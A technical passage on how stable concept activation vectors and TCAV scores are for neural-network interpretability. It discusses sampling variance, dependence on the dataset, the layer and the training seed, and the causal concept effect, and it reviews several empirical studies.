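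The equations in the proof also show where the vector settles. As $N$ grows, stripes become rare among the examples, and the probe assigns a low probability of "striped" to everything, including the striped images. All the concept examples then count fully and equally in the fit. A reference with activation $a$ counts in proportion to $e^{w\cdot a}$, so references that resemble the concept count more. Rearranging the equations gives

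$$w_\infty = \frac{n}{\lambda}\bigl(\bar a_{\text{concept}} - \tilde a_{\text{reference}}\bigr), \qquad \tilde a_{\text{reference}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a\,e^{w_\infty\cdot a}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{w_\infty\cdot a}]}$$

This is again a difference of means, but the reference average gives more weight to the concept-like references. The concept examples affect it only through their number and their average.

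### The 1/N law

The main theorem states that the gap between the fitted vector and its limit, multiplied by $\sqrt N$, approaches a normal distribution:

$$\sqrt N\,(w_N - w_\infty) \to \mathcal N(0, \Sigma)$$

At the optimum, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is zero. Each reference contributes one independent term to that gradient, so by the central limit theorem the average of the terms has a normally distributed error of order $1/\sqrt N$. Dividing this error by the curvature of the loss gives the error in the weights. The proof includes a separate correction because the software estimates the intercept from the same references.

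Wenkmann and Garreau measure instability by the total variance of the CAV, the sum of the variances of its coordinates. Under a further technical condition, which rules out rare but enormous vectors, this variance is approximately the sum of the diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ divided by $N$. Using ten times as many references therefore cuts the variance by a factor of ten and the typical error by a factor of about three.

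For the difference of means, the reference term in the previous section's covariance formula gives the same law exactly, at every $N$.

The extension to the SVM is less convincing. Wenkmann and Garreau write its loss as an average over all $n + N$ examples, so the concept examples' share of the loss, $n/(n+N)$, goes to zero as $N$ grows. If the intercept is free, the limiting loss has its minimum at $w = 0$, so a theorem about that limit can't show that the SVM converges to the concept's direction. Giving the concept and random examples equal total weight would avoid the problem. Wenkmann and Garreau do this in their proof for concept activation regions, where they show that the variance is at most a constant divided by $N$.

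### From the vector to the signs

The gradient $g$ in the sensitivity score does not depend on the references, so the score is approximately normal too. It approaches $S = g\cdot w_\infty$ as $N$ grows, with variance $V/N$, where $V = g^\top\Sigma\,g$ depends on how far the image's gradient points along the noisy directions of the CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau tested this on a single zebra image and found that the variance fell at about the predicted $1/N$ rate.

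TCAV uses only the sign of the score. If $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, the probability that the fitted CAV gives an image the wrong sign is

$$P(\text{wrong sign}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt N\,|S|}{\sqrt V}\right)$$

The ratio $|S|/\sqrt V$ compares the image's underlying sensitivity with the noise that a single reference example would bring. It does not depend on the length of the CAV. The table gives the probability of a wrong sign for several ratios.

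| $\lvert S\rvert/\sqrt V$ | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 400 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 38% | 16% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.03 | 46% | 38% | 27% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 49% | 46% | 42% | 16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The number of references needed to reduce the error to 5 per cent is about 2.7 divided by the square of the ratio, which gives 270 for a ratio of 0.1 and 27,000 for a ratio of 0.01. The fifth zebra image in the first section had a sensitivity score of 0.03. If the score's limit is also 0.03, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 with 50 references, the ratio is about 0.04 and the image needs roughly 1,500 references.

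When $S$ is exactly zero, the estimate is equally likely to be positive or negative at every $N$, because increasing $N$ reduces the noise but leaves it centered on zero.

### Can the score stay unstable?

Wenkmann and Garreau noticed in their image tests that the variance of the TCAV score hardly seemed to depend on $N$. They suggest that some images of a class lie "on or near" the border between positive and negative sensitivity and keep flipping from one to the other, so scores can stay unstable while the vectors settle. They offer this as an intuition and do not prove it.

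Schnoor and colleagues derive the variance of a single image's vote, which is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a positive sign. As the sample grows, this variance stays at its maximum of 1/4 only if the limit is exactly zero, which means the image is on the border, and it eventually vanishes for any other limit, however small. An image near the border can therefore be unstable at every sample size an analyst could practically use, as the row for 0.01 shows, but it would become stable with a large enough sample.

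The effect on the TCAV score also depends on whether borderline images flip together. Suppose 20 of 100 zebra images have a limit of exactly zero. The score has a standard deviation of 0.1 if they all flip as a block, which changes it by 0.2, but only 0.02 if they flip independently, because most of the changes cancel. All the images share one CAV, so their errors are usually correlated. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore argue that the covariance between two borderline images does not shrink as $N$ grows.

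Exact zeros should be rare, because they need a gradient exactly perpendicular to the limiting CAV. (An image whose gradient is itself zero causes no instability, because its sensitivity is zero for every CAV.) If the ratios of a class's images are spread smoothly around zero, the images in serious doubt are those with a ratio within about $1/\sqrt N$ of zero. Quadrupling $N$ halves the width of this band and roughly halves the share of images in it. The score cannot move by more than the share of images that flip, so its standard deviation should also roughly halve, and its variance should fall at about the same $1/N$ rate as that of the vector.

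Sensitivity scores of exactly zero arise naturally when the network ignores a concept, such as colour in the two-number layer of the first section. Suppose the CAV converges to the exact colour direction as the number of random references grows. Each fitted CAV will still tilt slightly to one side or the other, and that side determines the sign of every sensitivity score. The TCAV score is then 1 in half of the runs and 0 in the other half. Using a million references would make the tilt tiny but leave these odds unchanged. So a neutral concept, which should score 0.5, can score 0 or 1 in every run.

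Schnoor and colleagues tested the class-level behaviour on photographs of birds, with ten visual attributes as concepts, ten species as classes and three networks. They used the difference of means and redrew the examples 250 times for each setting, with 40, 160 or 400 examples in total. On average, the variance of the ordinary TCAV score fell with more examples, though generally more slowly than $1/N$. They explain the slower rate partly by saturation. The score must lie between 0 and 1, which limits its variance, so reducing the noise has little effect on the variance while the noise is still large. Their results give no sign that the variance typically stops falling as examples are added.

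### The measured variation

Wenkmann and Garreau ran experiments on four kinds of data. They varied the number of random reference examples, up to 200 or 300 depending on the data. For each number, they fitted a batch of CAVs to fresh random draws and computed the variance across the batch. They repeated this ten times in most settings.

- For images, they used the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" with the class "zebra", at two middle stages of ResNet-50.
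- For tables, they trained small networks to predict from personal records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, with "male" and "female" as concepts.
- For text, they used film reviews, with positive, negative and neutral adjectives as concepts. The models were BERT, a language model that turns text into activations for tasks such as classification, and SmolLM2, a small chat model.
- For images combined with text, they measured how well CLIP, a model that compares pictures with captions, matches zebra pictures to "a photo of a zebra". They also tested LLaVA-1.5, a chat model that accepts pictures.

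The random references were drawn with replacement from a fixed pool of 1,000 images or 50,000 text items. The results therefore show how much a CAV varies when analysts share a pool. It could vary more when analysts assemble their own pools.

Wenkmann and Garreau fit a curve $a/N + b$ to each result, where $b$ is the part that remains however many references are used. The table shows the standard deviation of the TCAV score between runs at $N$ = 10 and $N$ = 200, calculated as the square root of their fitted curves.

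| Data and layer | Logistic regression | SVM | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, ResNet-50 "layer3" | 0.09 → 0.03 | 0.10 → 0.08 | 0.08 → 0.02 |
| Income, first hidden layer | 0.39 → 0.14 | 0.39 → 0.24 | 0.43 → 0.10 |
| Film reviews, BERT layer 4 | 0.24 → 0.16 | 0.25 → 0.19 | 0.21 → 0.05 |
| Zebra caption, CLIP layer 8 | 0.13 → 0.05 | 0.20 → 0.14 | no fit reported |

A difference of 0.2 between two runs with 200 references each would be surprising in ResNet-50 with any of the three methods, but common in the income network with an SVM. With ten references, the income scores are close to useless because their standard deviation of 0.4 is close to the maximum possible value of 0.5.

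Wenkmann and Garreau conclude that the score's variance levels off, either immediately or after a short initial fall. That describes the SVM fairly well, but not the difference of means. In BERT's layer 4, the variance for the difference of means has a floor of practically zero and falls twentyfold between 10 and 200 references, in proportion to $1/N$.

The hard 0-or-1 vote is unlikely to be the main reason for the levelling off, because all three methods use it. The vectors are a more likely cause. The same kind of curve, fitted to the total variance of the CAV in BERT's layer 4, has a floor of 0.30 for the SVM, 0.10 for logistic regression and practically zero for the difference of means. For the TCAV score, the floors are 0.037, 0.023 and practically zero. Wenkmann and Garreau give all three fits for six layers, two each for images, income and text. The difference of means has the lowest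 floor for both the vector and the score in all six layers, and the full ranking of the three methods is the same on both measures in five. This isn't conclusive, since each method has its own limiting direction and so its own borderline images, but it suggests that many of the scores stayed unstable because their vectors had not settled.

The theory predicts no floor for the vector, so the floor must come from something the theory leaves out. For the SVM, the obvious candidate is the randomness of the optimiser, which the theory excludes and which Martin found to be a large part of the variation in Inception v3. In the income network, however, Wenkmann and Garreau found that changing the random seed of the fit made almost no difference. The conflict may come from the number of dimensions, since the income network's activations are short lists of numbers and an image classifier's contain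 hundreds of thousands. Dimension could also explain the floor for logistic regression, because the theorem keeps the number of dimensions fixed while $N$ grows, and 200 references in 401,408 dimensions are far from that limit.

### Vector length and the comparison of methods

Total variance depends on the length of the vector. Doubling every CAV quadruples its variance and has no effect on any TCAV score. FastCAV shows how misleading this can be. It equals the difference of means multiplied by $N/(n+N)$, so with $n$ fixed concept examples, its total variance before any rescaling is proportional to

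$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{N}{n+N}\right)^2 = \frac{N}{(n+N)^2}$$

With 50 concept examples, FastCAV's variance rises until $N$ reaches 50 and then falls, although its direction becomes steadier as $N$ grows. At $N$ = 50, its variance is a quarter of that of the difference of means, but the two vectors have exactly the same direction.

A comparison between methods is therefore meaningful only if all the vectors have the same length. Wenkmann and Garreau do not say whether they scaled their CAVs to length one, but their results suggest that they did. The total variance of such vectors can't exceed 1, and at $N$ = 10 all their fitted curves for CAVs lie between 0.24 and 0.97, for both small income networks and huge image layers. Unscaled activations with 401,408 coordinates would almost certainly give values of a different order of magnitude.

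If the vectors have unit length, the average cosine similarity between two independently fitted CAVs is one minus the variance. For "layer2" of ResNet-50 with 50 references, the fitted curves give similarities of 0.45 for the SVM, 0.75 for logistic regression and 0.84 for the difference of means. These values agree reasonably well with those Schmalwasser and colleagues measured. With 200 references, two CAVs for the same concept would typically be about 60 degrees apart for the SVM, 30 for logistic regression and 18 for the difference of means.

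Whether the CAVs were scaled to length one also affects how to interpret the tests of other settings. Wenkmann and Garreau varied the layer, the scaling of the activations, the strength of the penalty and the optimiser in the income network. The variance of the CAV fell with $N$ every time, though its level differed between settings, and a stronger penalty lowered it. If the vectors had length one, this lower variance is a real gain in stability, and it fits the finding that a strong penalty moves logistic regression towards the difference of means. Otherwise, the variance could be lower only because a stronger penalty also makes the vector shorter.

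### The number and purity of concept examples

All these figures describe analysts who share the same concept examples. Analysts who collect their own pictures of stripes will disagree more, and extra references can't remove the added disagreement. Schnoor and colleagues show that, for the difference of means, each group adds to the total variance its own variance divided by its number of examples. If the two groups are equally variable and the analyst has 50 concept images and 50 references, each group contributes half of the total. Increasing the references to 500 lowers the total by 45 per cent, and an unlimited number would lower it by 50 per cent.

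The chance of a wrong sign then also has a floor. With unlimited references, the same formula gives this floor if $N$ is the number of concept examples and $V$ reflects their variability. For a ratio of 0.1, the floor is 29 per cent with 30 concept examples, 24 per cent with 50 and 14 per cent with 120.

Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of concept examples while keeping the procedure for the reference examples fixed. More concept examples generally made the CAVs and the sensitivity scores more stable for all four kinds of data. The TCAV score again behaved less predictably.

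The number of examples needed depends on the concept and on how the analyst uses the vector. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) adds maps to TCAV that show where in an image the network detects a concept. It uses 30 images for each concept collected with a search engine, along with 500 random images, and reports that a stability experiment supports 30 as a reasonable number. But it uses the difference of means, the most stable of the three methods, and then averages the vector over all positions in the image, which leaves one number per channel. This averaging discards noise that depends on where things appear in an image. An SVM fitted to the full list of activations may well need more than 30 images. For a simple texture such as stripes, Martin's deletion test suggests that fewer than 30 may be enough.

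Random images among the concept examples also make a wrong sign more likely, because they shorten the difference of means but do not reduce the noise from the references. If half of the concept images are random, $S$ halves on average and a ratio of 0.1 becomes 0.05. With 100 references, the chance of a wrong sign then rises from 16 to 31 per cent, and the analyst needs 400 references to bring it back to 16. In general, if a share $q$ of the concept examples is random, the analyst needs $1/(1-q)^2$ times as many references, so a share of 10 per cent requires only about a quarter more.

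This calculation covers only random impurities, not a feature that the concept pictures share, such as the fabric close-ups in the previous section. Wenkmann and Garreau similarly warn that, in their own test, a larger concept set reduces sampling noise but may still represent the concept badly.

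## Dependence on the dataset, the layer and the training run

Suppose two analysts fit a CAV for "striped" to the same network, each with so many examples that refitting hardly changes the vector. If one took the striped pictures from fabric catalogues and the other from wildlife photographs, their vectors will still differ. For the difference of means, the gap between the vectors of analysts A and B is

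$$w_A - w_B = \bigl[(\mu^A_{\text{concept}} - \mu^A_{\text{reference}}) - (\mu^B_{\text{concept}} - \mu^B_{\text{reference}})\bigr] + \text{sampling noise}$$

Using more reference examples reduces the noise they contribute at the 1/N rate that Wenkmann and Garreau derived. It doesn't change the difference between the quantities that two analysts are measuring, which would remain even if each measured theirs perfectly. Moving to another layer or retraining the network also changes the quantity being measured. The vectors then have different coordinates, so only the scores are comparable. An analyst can distinguish such a change from sampling noise by repeating the analysis several times within each setting. If the results differ much more between settings than between repeats, more examples of the same kind won't remove the difference.

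### One network, two probe datasets

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), explained one network with two probe datasets. The network was a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into the 365 scene classes of the Places365 dataset. The probe datasets were ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). Both are part of Broden, so an analyst who takes concept images from Broden may mix them without noticing.

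For each of 32 fairly common concepts, the researchers fitted one logistic regression probe per dataset to the activations just before the classification step. The probes' average AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random image with the concept above a random image without it, was 92 per cent in ADE20k and 88 per cent in Pascal. Yet the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and −0.02 for "rock", although the "rock" probes had AUCs of 93 and 83 per cent.

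A similarity of 0.08 is an angle of about 85 degrees. If a class's gradient pointed in a random direction, two CAVs that far apart would give it the same sign about 53 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Each TCAV score at this layer is exactly 0 or 1, so a change of sign switches the score from one to the other.

Some of the gap may still be noise. A concept that appears in 1 per cent of ADE20k has only about 120 positive training images, while its CAV has 512 dimensions. Comparing CAVs trained on two halves of ADE20k would show how much noise to expect. The choice of classifier may also widen the gap, because a probe's weights partly cancel distracting features, which differ between datasets. Using the difference of means instead might have given more similar vectors.

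The images do differ, however. Dogs appear in 12 per cent of Pascal's images and 0.5 per cent of ADE20k's. According to the appendix of the 2022 preprint of *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, a "bedroom" in Pascal tends to be a close view of a person or animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k shows the whole room. A CAV for "bed" fitted to Pascal may therefore partly represent sleeping animals.

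Two other kinds of explanation also changed with the dataset. One predicts the network's output from the concept labels of each image. For the class "cornfield", it picked out field, plant, sky and streetlight with ADE20k, but tyre, sky, dog, water and signboard with Pascal. The other, NetDissect, names each neuron after the concept that activates it most. Of 123 neurons, 60 (69 in the preprint) received very different names from the two datasets, including one named pool table with ADE20k and horse with Pascal. In the preprint, only seven of the 69 responded strongly to both of their concepts, so neurons that respond to several things seem to explain few of these differences.

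Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data and applying an explanation only to images like those in the probe dataset. They concede that few datasets have concept labels, so analysts often have little choice of dataset.

They also question the concepts themselves. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower" assumes that the network recognises these objects first and infers the room from them, which is doubtful if the concepts are harder to recognise than the room. The researchers compared the two using normalised average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the right images first and adjusts for how common they are. The median was 7.6 per cent for Broden's concepts and 37.5 per cent for the Places365 classes. For a dataset of bird photographs, it was 2.3 per cent for the concepts and 65.9 per cent for the species.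 "Bathroom" scored 43.3 per cent, and the five concepts that contributed most to its explanation all scored lower, from 39.9 per cent for "toilet" to 9.6 per cent for "screen door".

The comparison puts the concepts at some disadvantage, because the scene network learned its classes by adjusting all its layers, whereas the concept probes were linear classifiers on top of a finished network, and some concepts had little more than ten positive examples. A network could also combine many weak cues into a confident prediction of "bathroom". Low learnability is therefore a reason for caution about a concept, but it doesn't prove that the network ignores it. Ramaswamy and colleagues treat high learnability as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

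### The reference examples help define the concept

A CAV points away from the reference examples as much as it points towards the concept. Nicolson and colleagues studied the consequences in a network that detects melanoma. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on skin photographs from ISIC 2019 and took 12 clinical concepts from the Derm7pt collection, in which experts had marked structures as regular, irregular or absent. They added three possible confounders by hand: dark corners, dark borders and rulers. Each concept had 70 images and 30 reference sets.

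The probes for the clinical concepts were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate, little better than guessing, when the reference images were random skin images. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent when the references were images without the structure, but CAVs with opposite meanings then tended to be the most similar. The CAV for regular vascular structures had a similarity of 0.11 with the CAV for irregular ones, and zero or less with those for all other concepts.

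Nicolson and colleagues suspect the shared references, and for the difference of means the algebra supports them. Let $p$ be the change in the average activation when vascular structures are present, and let $r$ be the further change if they are regular, or $-r$ if they are irregular. Against "absent" references, the two CAVs are $p + r$ and $p - r$, and their dot product is

$$(p + r)\cdot(p - r) = \lVert p\rVert^2 - \lVert r\rVert^2$$

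If presence matters more than regularity, both vectors mainly represent the presence of vascular structures. If a share $q$ of random references has such structures, half of them regular, the common part shrinks to $(1-q)\,p$. The opposed concepts then separate more clearly, though the probes may be less accurate. An analyst studying regularity should contrast regular with irregular structures directly, which gives $2r$. This is the "relative" CAV that Kim and colleagues proposed.

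The same effect appears in Elements, a synthetic dataset that Nicolson and colleagues built to have known answers. Each image shows four simple objects with a colour, a shape and a texture, and the classes are combinations such as "striped triangles". In a version with three colours, the CAVs for red, green and blue had negative similarities to each other, so the red CAV also meant "not green and not blue". The researchers attribute this to how the network encodes colours that exclude each other, but the references alone could produce these negative similarities. If the network stores $k$ colours as vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, subtracting their average from each one gives vectors with a similarity of $-1/(k-1)$, which is −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six. Nicolson and colleagues did find weaker negative similarities with six colours.

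### Related concepts and position in the image

Nicolson and colleagues also used Elements to study concepts that occur together in the training data. In the standard version of the dataset, colour and shape are independent, and only "striped" and "triangle" score high across several layers for the class "striped triangles". They then trained a network on images in which only triangles could be red, though triangles could also be other colours. The CAVs for red and triangle became more similar, or "entangled" in the paper's terms, and red now also scored high for striped triangles.

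They conclude that the high score for red is misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, whatever their colour. The network can therefore recognise the class without red, but red may still slightly raise the class's score. That would never cause a mistake in these images, because everything red in them is a triangle. Striped red squares, which the network never saw in training, would be a stricter test.

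Associations between concepts are less clear in photographs. For an ImageNet classifier, the concepts most similar to "sidewalk" were bicycle, road and hedge. Many of the hedge pictures showed a hedge beside a road or path, so the association between hedge and sidewalk came from the probe dataset.

A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears in the images. In a convolutional network, the CAV can be reshaped to the layer's spatial grid, and the length of the vector at each position gives a map of which regions contribute to the sensitivity score. When Nicolson and colleagues fitted CAVs to images with stripes only on the left, the right half of this map was almost zero. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the "striped left" CAV scored high, while the "striped right" CAV often did not differ significantly from random ones. Both results are correct, because the two CAVs measure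 sensitivity to stripes in different places. An analyst whose striped pictures all have their subject in the same place will get a CAV specific to that location without having chosen to.

Such maps exposed a fault in the skin-lesion analysis: the CAV for dark borders was strong only at the top of the image, so it represented a dark top border. Randomly flipping the concept images raised the accuracy of the confounder probes and made their scores significant at more layers, but the map for dark borders changed little. Even with flipping, "ruler" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at a later one, although the accuracies of the two probes differed by less than one percentage point.

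### Why layers disagree

The sensitivity scores at two layers are related by the chain rule. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the later layer's activation with respect to the earlier one's, and let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the class logit at the later layer. Then

$$S_{\text{early}}(x) = g(x)\cdot J(x)\,v_{\text{early}}, \qquad S_{\text{late}}(x) = g(x)\cdot v_{\text{late}}$$

The two scores must have the same sign if the network maps the early CAV to the direction of the late one. But $J(x)$ differs from image to image. The most common non-linear step, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Adding 1 to an input of 2 therefore raises the output by 1, while adding 1 to an input of −3 leaves the output at zero. No single vector in the later layer can match the early CAV for both inputs.

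Nicolson and colleagues prove more generally that an early CAV and a later-layer vector have the same effect for every possible activation only if the layers between them compute a linear function plus a function that repeats exactly with each step along the early CAV. Trained networks are unlikely to have this form. For "striped" in ResNet-50, they searched for the later-layer vector that best matched the early CAV, and some error always remained. The ordinary later-layer CAVs matched less well than this vector but better than CAVs from random images.

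TCAV does not need exact equivalence, because it uses only the sign. In practice most layers agree. Nicolson and colleagues counted the layers where the score was above the level of random CAVs and turned the count into an index, which is 1 when all layers agree and 0 when they split evenly. The index averaged 0.87 across 96 combinations of concept and class in ResNet-50, and 0.84 across 690 combinations in Elements. But it was 0.5 or less for 14 per cent of the ResNet-50 combinations and 23 per cent of the Elements ones, so in those cases at least a quarter of the layers gave the opposite result to the rest.

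Layers can give conflicting results even when the probes are accurate. In ResNet-50, the probes for "striped" were more than 96 per cent accurate at every layer tested. Results from one late layer indicated that stripes count towards the classes "tiger" and "leopard", while those from earlier layers showed no sensitivity. The layers may represent different versions of the concept. Images generated to match the "car" CAVs showed box-like shapes for the early layers and recognisable parts of cars for the later ones. A network could respond to one version and not the other, in which case the disagreement between layers reflects how the network works.

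Nicolson and colleagues therefore recommend fitting CAVs at several layers, checking that the similarities between related concepts make sense, and mapping where each CAV is strong. These checks supplement probe accuracy and the significance test. In the skin-lesion case, many clinical concepts had consistent scores across layers, and the irregular structures scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. An analyst who looked only at the scores would probably have accepted them. The researchers rejected them all because the probes with random references were inaccurate and those with "absent" references gave the wrong similarities between concepts.

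### Training for agreement

*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) treats disagreement between layers as a fault to remove. Its method starts with ordinary CAVs from many layers. First, a small network for each layer learns to compress that layer's CAVs to a common length, usually 4,096 numbers, and to reconstruct them. Next, another network brings the compressed CAVs for one concept closer together across layers and pushes them away from CAVs fitted to random images. Finally, an attention module learns how much weight to give each layer and combines the CAVs into a single "global" CAV. The decoders from the first stage convert this vector back into each layer's coordinates, where the TCAV score is computed as usual.

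The last stage minimises a weighted sum of the variance of the TCAV scores across layers and a penalty on reconstructed vectors that differ from the originals. By default, the variance has three times the weight of the penalty. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across layers for the class "zebra", before and after the treatment.

| Concept | GoogLeNet | ResNet50V2 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
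| Striped | 0.78 ± 0.19 → 0.70 ± 0.04 | 0.59 ± 0.07 → 0.60 ± 0.05 | 0.60 ± 0.15 → 0.60 ± 0.02 |
| Zigzagged | 0.65 ± 0.23 → 0.50 ± 0.03 | 0.58 ± 0.05 → 0.60 ± 0.05 | 0.62 ± 0.10 → 0.63 ± 0.03 |
| Dotted | 0.46 ± 0.22 → 0.37 ± 0.02 | 0.47 ± 0.06 → 0.48 ± 0.05 | 0.48 ± 0.13 → 0.41 ± 0.02 |

The spread falls in every case, most of all for "dotted" in GoogLeNet. But the method minimises this spread during training, so the fall shows that the optimisation worked and is little evidence of whether the scores are right. Scoring 0.5 at every layer for every concept would also eliminate the spread, and the scores did collapse to about 0.5 when the researchers switched off the terms that keep the vectors close to the originals.

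He and colleagues argue that the treatment also removes spurious importance, and in GoogLeNet "zigzagged" does drop to neutral while "striped" stays at 0.70. But in ResNet50V2 the two concepts end with the same score, and in MobileNetV2 "zigzagged" stays slightly ahead. If the treatment found the true influence of stripes, "striped" should score clearly higher than "zigzagged" in these two networks as well, unless the networks treat zigzags as stripes.

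Fusing layers reduces the influence of an error confined to one layer, whatever the training target. For example, He and colleagues altered the "dotted" pictures so that their activations at one GoogLeNet layer resembled those of striped ones. The ordinary score for "dotted" at that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the fused score rose only from 0.38 to 0.49. Fusion can't average away an error in the probe dataset, because that error affects every layer. And if stripes really matter for tigers only at a late layer, as Nicolson and colleagues' scores suggest, a method that penalises differences between layers will tend to hide that difference.

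### One layer as a stand-in for others

Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, measure agreement between layers instead of training for it. They propose running TCAV only at the penultimate layer and using the result for the layers shortly before it. At the penultimate layer, each CAV scores exactly 0 or 1, depending on the sign of its dot product with the class weights, so one dot product replaces a pass through the network for each image. In their tests, this cut the running time by 12 to 32 per cent.

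Nicolson and colleagues exclude this kind of layer, where the score has a different meaning. If 30 CAVs average 0.8, then 24 of them gave 1 and six gave 0. The 0.8 mostly reflects sampling noise, since it depends on how often a new draw of references changes the sign rather than on how widely the concept's influence holds across the zebra images. With enough references, it would normally move to 0 or 1.

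Aslam and colleagues check whether the substitution is safe by measuring the agreement between two layers, defined as one minus the average absolute difference between the layers' TCAV scores. The table shows other layers' agreement with the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, from the nearest layer to the farthest. The first four columns of numbers use the difference of means. The datasets contain faces (CelebA), skin lesions (ISIC) and synthetic shapes (SCDB).

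| Layer | CelebA | ISIC | SCDB | ImageNet | ImageNet with SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| layer4.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| layer4.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| layer4.0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| layer3.5 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| layer3.4 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

The top row is weak evidence because ResNet-50 only averages over positions between layer4.2 and the penultimate layer. Averaging and the difference of means are both linear, so the two layers must give the same sign when the examples are the same. The lower rows are a real test, and the result depends on the dataset. The stand-in works for faces and skin lesions, but for stripes and four animal classes in ImageNet, agreement falls to 0.24. The scores there differ by 0.76 on average and usually support opposite conclusions. On CelebA, DenseNet-121 has an agreement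 of only 0.20 at the layer closest to the penultimate one, but 1.00 one layer earlier. Aslam and colleagues recommend the SVM for complex problems such as ImageNet, but its agreement on ImageNet also falls below 0.75, their informal threshold for strong agreement, within four layers.

This agreement is more informative than agreement that a method has been trained to produce, because it can fail. But it can't show that an explanation is right, since layers that share a faulty set of examples can agree almost perfectly. The skin-lesion concepts in these tests come from Derm7pt, with "absent" images as references, the same choice that led Nicolson and colleagues to doubt what their CAVs represented.

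### Retraining the same architecture

All these comparisons concern a single trained network. *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?* (Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an explanation still holds when the network is retrained. The network, AFNet, detects atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in ten-second segments of an electrocardiogram. The data were 84 recordings of about a day each, and the original network reached an AUC of 0.976 on unseen patients.

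The researchers defined three concepts from the annotations in the recordings: irregular timing of the heartbeats, abnormal ("ectopic") beats, and distance in time from a change of rhythm. For each concept at each of three depths, they fitted 200 CAVs, each to a new random selection of up to 300 examples per side, and compared their scores with those of 200 CAVs fitted to random labels. Irregular timing is part of what defines atrial fibrillation, so a CAV might simply detect the diagnosis. To avoid this, they fitted the CAVs only to pieces without atrial fibrillation.

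They then trained four more networks with the same data split and settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. In the table, a plus means the concept significantly favoured a prediction of atrial fibrillation, a minus means it significantly counted against that prediction, and a zero means the result was not significant. The first sign in each row is for the original network.

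| Concept | Depth | Five networks | Jennah and colleagues' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | early | + + + + + | replicates |
| Irregular timing | middle | − − + + 0 | reversal |
| Irregular timing | final | + 0 + 0 + | inconclusive |
| Ectopic beats | early | + + + + + | replicates |
| Ectopic beats | middle | − − + + + | reversal |
| Ectopic beats | final | + 0 + + + | inconclusive |
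| Distance to rhythm change | early | + − − − + | reversal |
| Distance to rhythm change | middle | 0 − − − − | replicates |
| Distance to rhythm change | final | − 0 − + + | reversal |

Of the nine combinations, three were counted as replicated, two as inconclusive and four as directionally unstable. One of the three replications does not strictly meet the rule, which also required a significant result in the original network. The other two are both at the early depth. A combination counts as directionally unstable if even one retrained network contradicts the original, but in all four cases at least two did.

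Fitting 200 CAVs per network separates sampling noise from the effect of retraining. Most networks gave a clear sign, but the sign differed between networks. If this variation had come only from the draw of examples, the 200 fits within each network would have scattered around the random level, and few results would have been significant. However, with 200 fits even a weak influence can be significant, so some reversals may be between two weak influences.

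This case study covers one architecture, one dataset and five seeds. Jennah and colleagues say it shows that such reversals can occur, but not how often. A reversal also doesn't prove that TCAV was wrong about either network. Two equally accurate networks can rely on different features, so both signs may be correct. For a hospital that uses one fixed network, the relevant result is the one for that network, but a general claim about what this kind of detector learns requires testing several trained networks.

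Researchers need a second measure of a concept's influence to tell whether the networks or the explanations vary. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, used an image generator that can strengthen one feature of a skin lesion, and recorded how the classifier's output changed. They compared rankings of seven concepts across networks that differed only in their seed. The average correlation between the networks' rankings was 0.88 with this method and 0.32 with TCAV. The networks therefore responded similarly to the edited images, which suggests that much of the disagreement between the TCAV rankings came from TCAV itself.

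Rahman and colleagues also trained 16 networks to detect one known concept each. The generator identified the right concept in all 16, and TCAV did so in 11. However, the generator's control for pigmentation changed another feature, a blue-whitish veil, more than it changed pigmentation. The most stable method, with a correlation of 0.98 between seeds, was a regression of the network's output on concept scores and image colour. This regression measures association, so it can credit one concept with the influence of another that occurs alongside it.

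## Goyal et al.: high scores for concepts the network ignores

A concept that often appears together with a class can get a high TCAV score even if the network doesn't use it, a problem known as confounding. Goyal and colleagues illustrate this with a bicycle classifier. Suppose cars and bicycles have a correlation of 0.8 in the training photographs, but the network has learned to recognise bicycles without using the cars. Editing the cars out would barely change the bicycle output, but a method that relies on correlations may still give "car" as a reason for the prediction.

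### The Causal Concept Effect

Goyal and colleagues define a concept's importance by the result of such an edit. The Causal Concept Effect (CaCE) is the average change in the classifier's output when the concept is switched on or off and everything else stays fixed:

$$\text{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid do(C=0)]$$

Here $f(I)$ is the probability the classifier gives to a class for image $I$, and $do(C=1)$ means intervening to put the concept into the image. Without the $do$, the formula compares images that happen to contain the concept with images that don't. Goyal and colleagues call this version ConExp and use it as a baseline.

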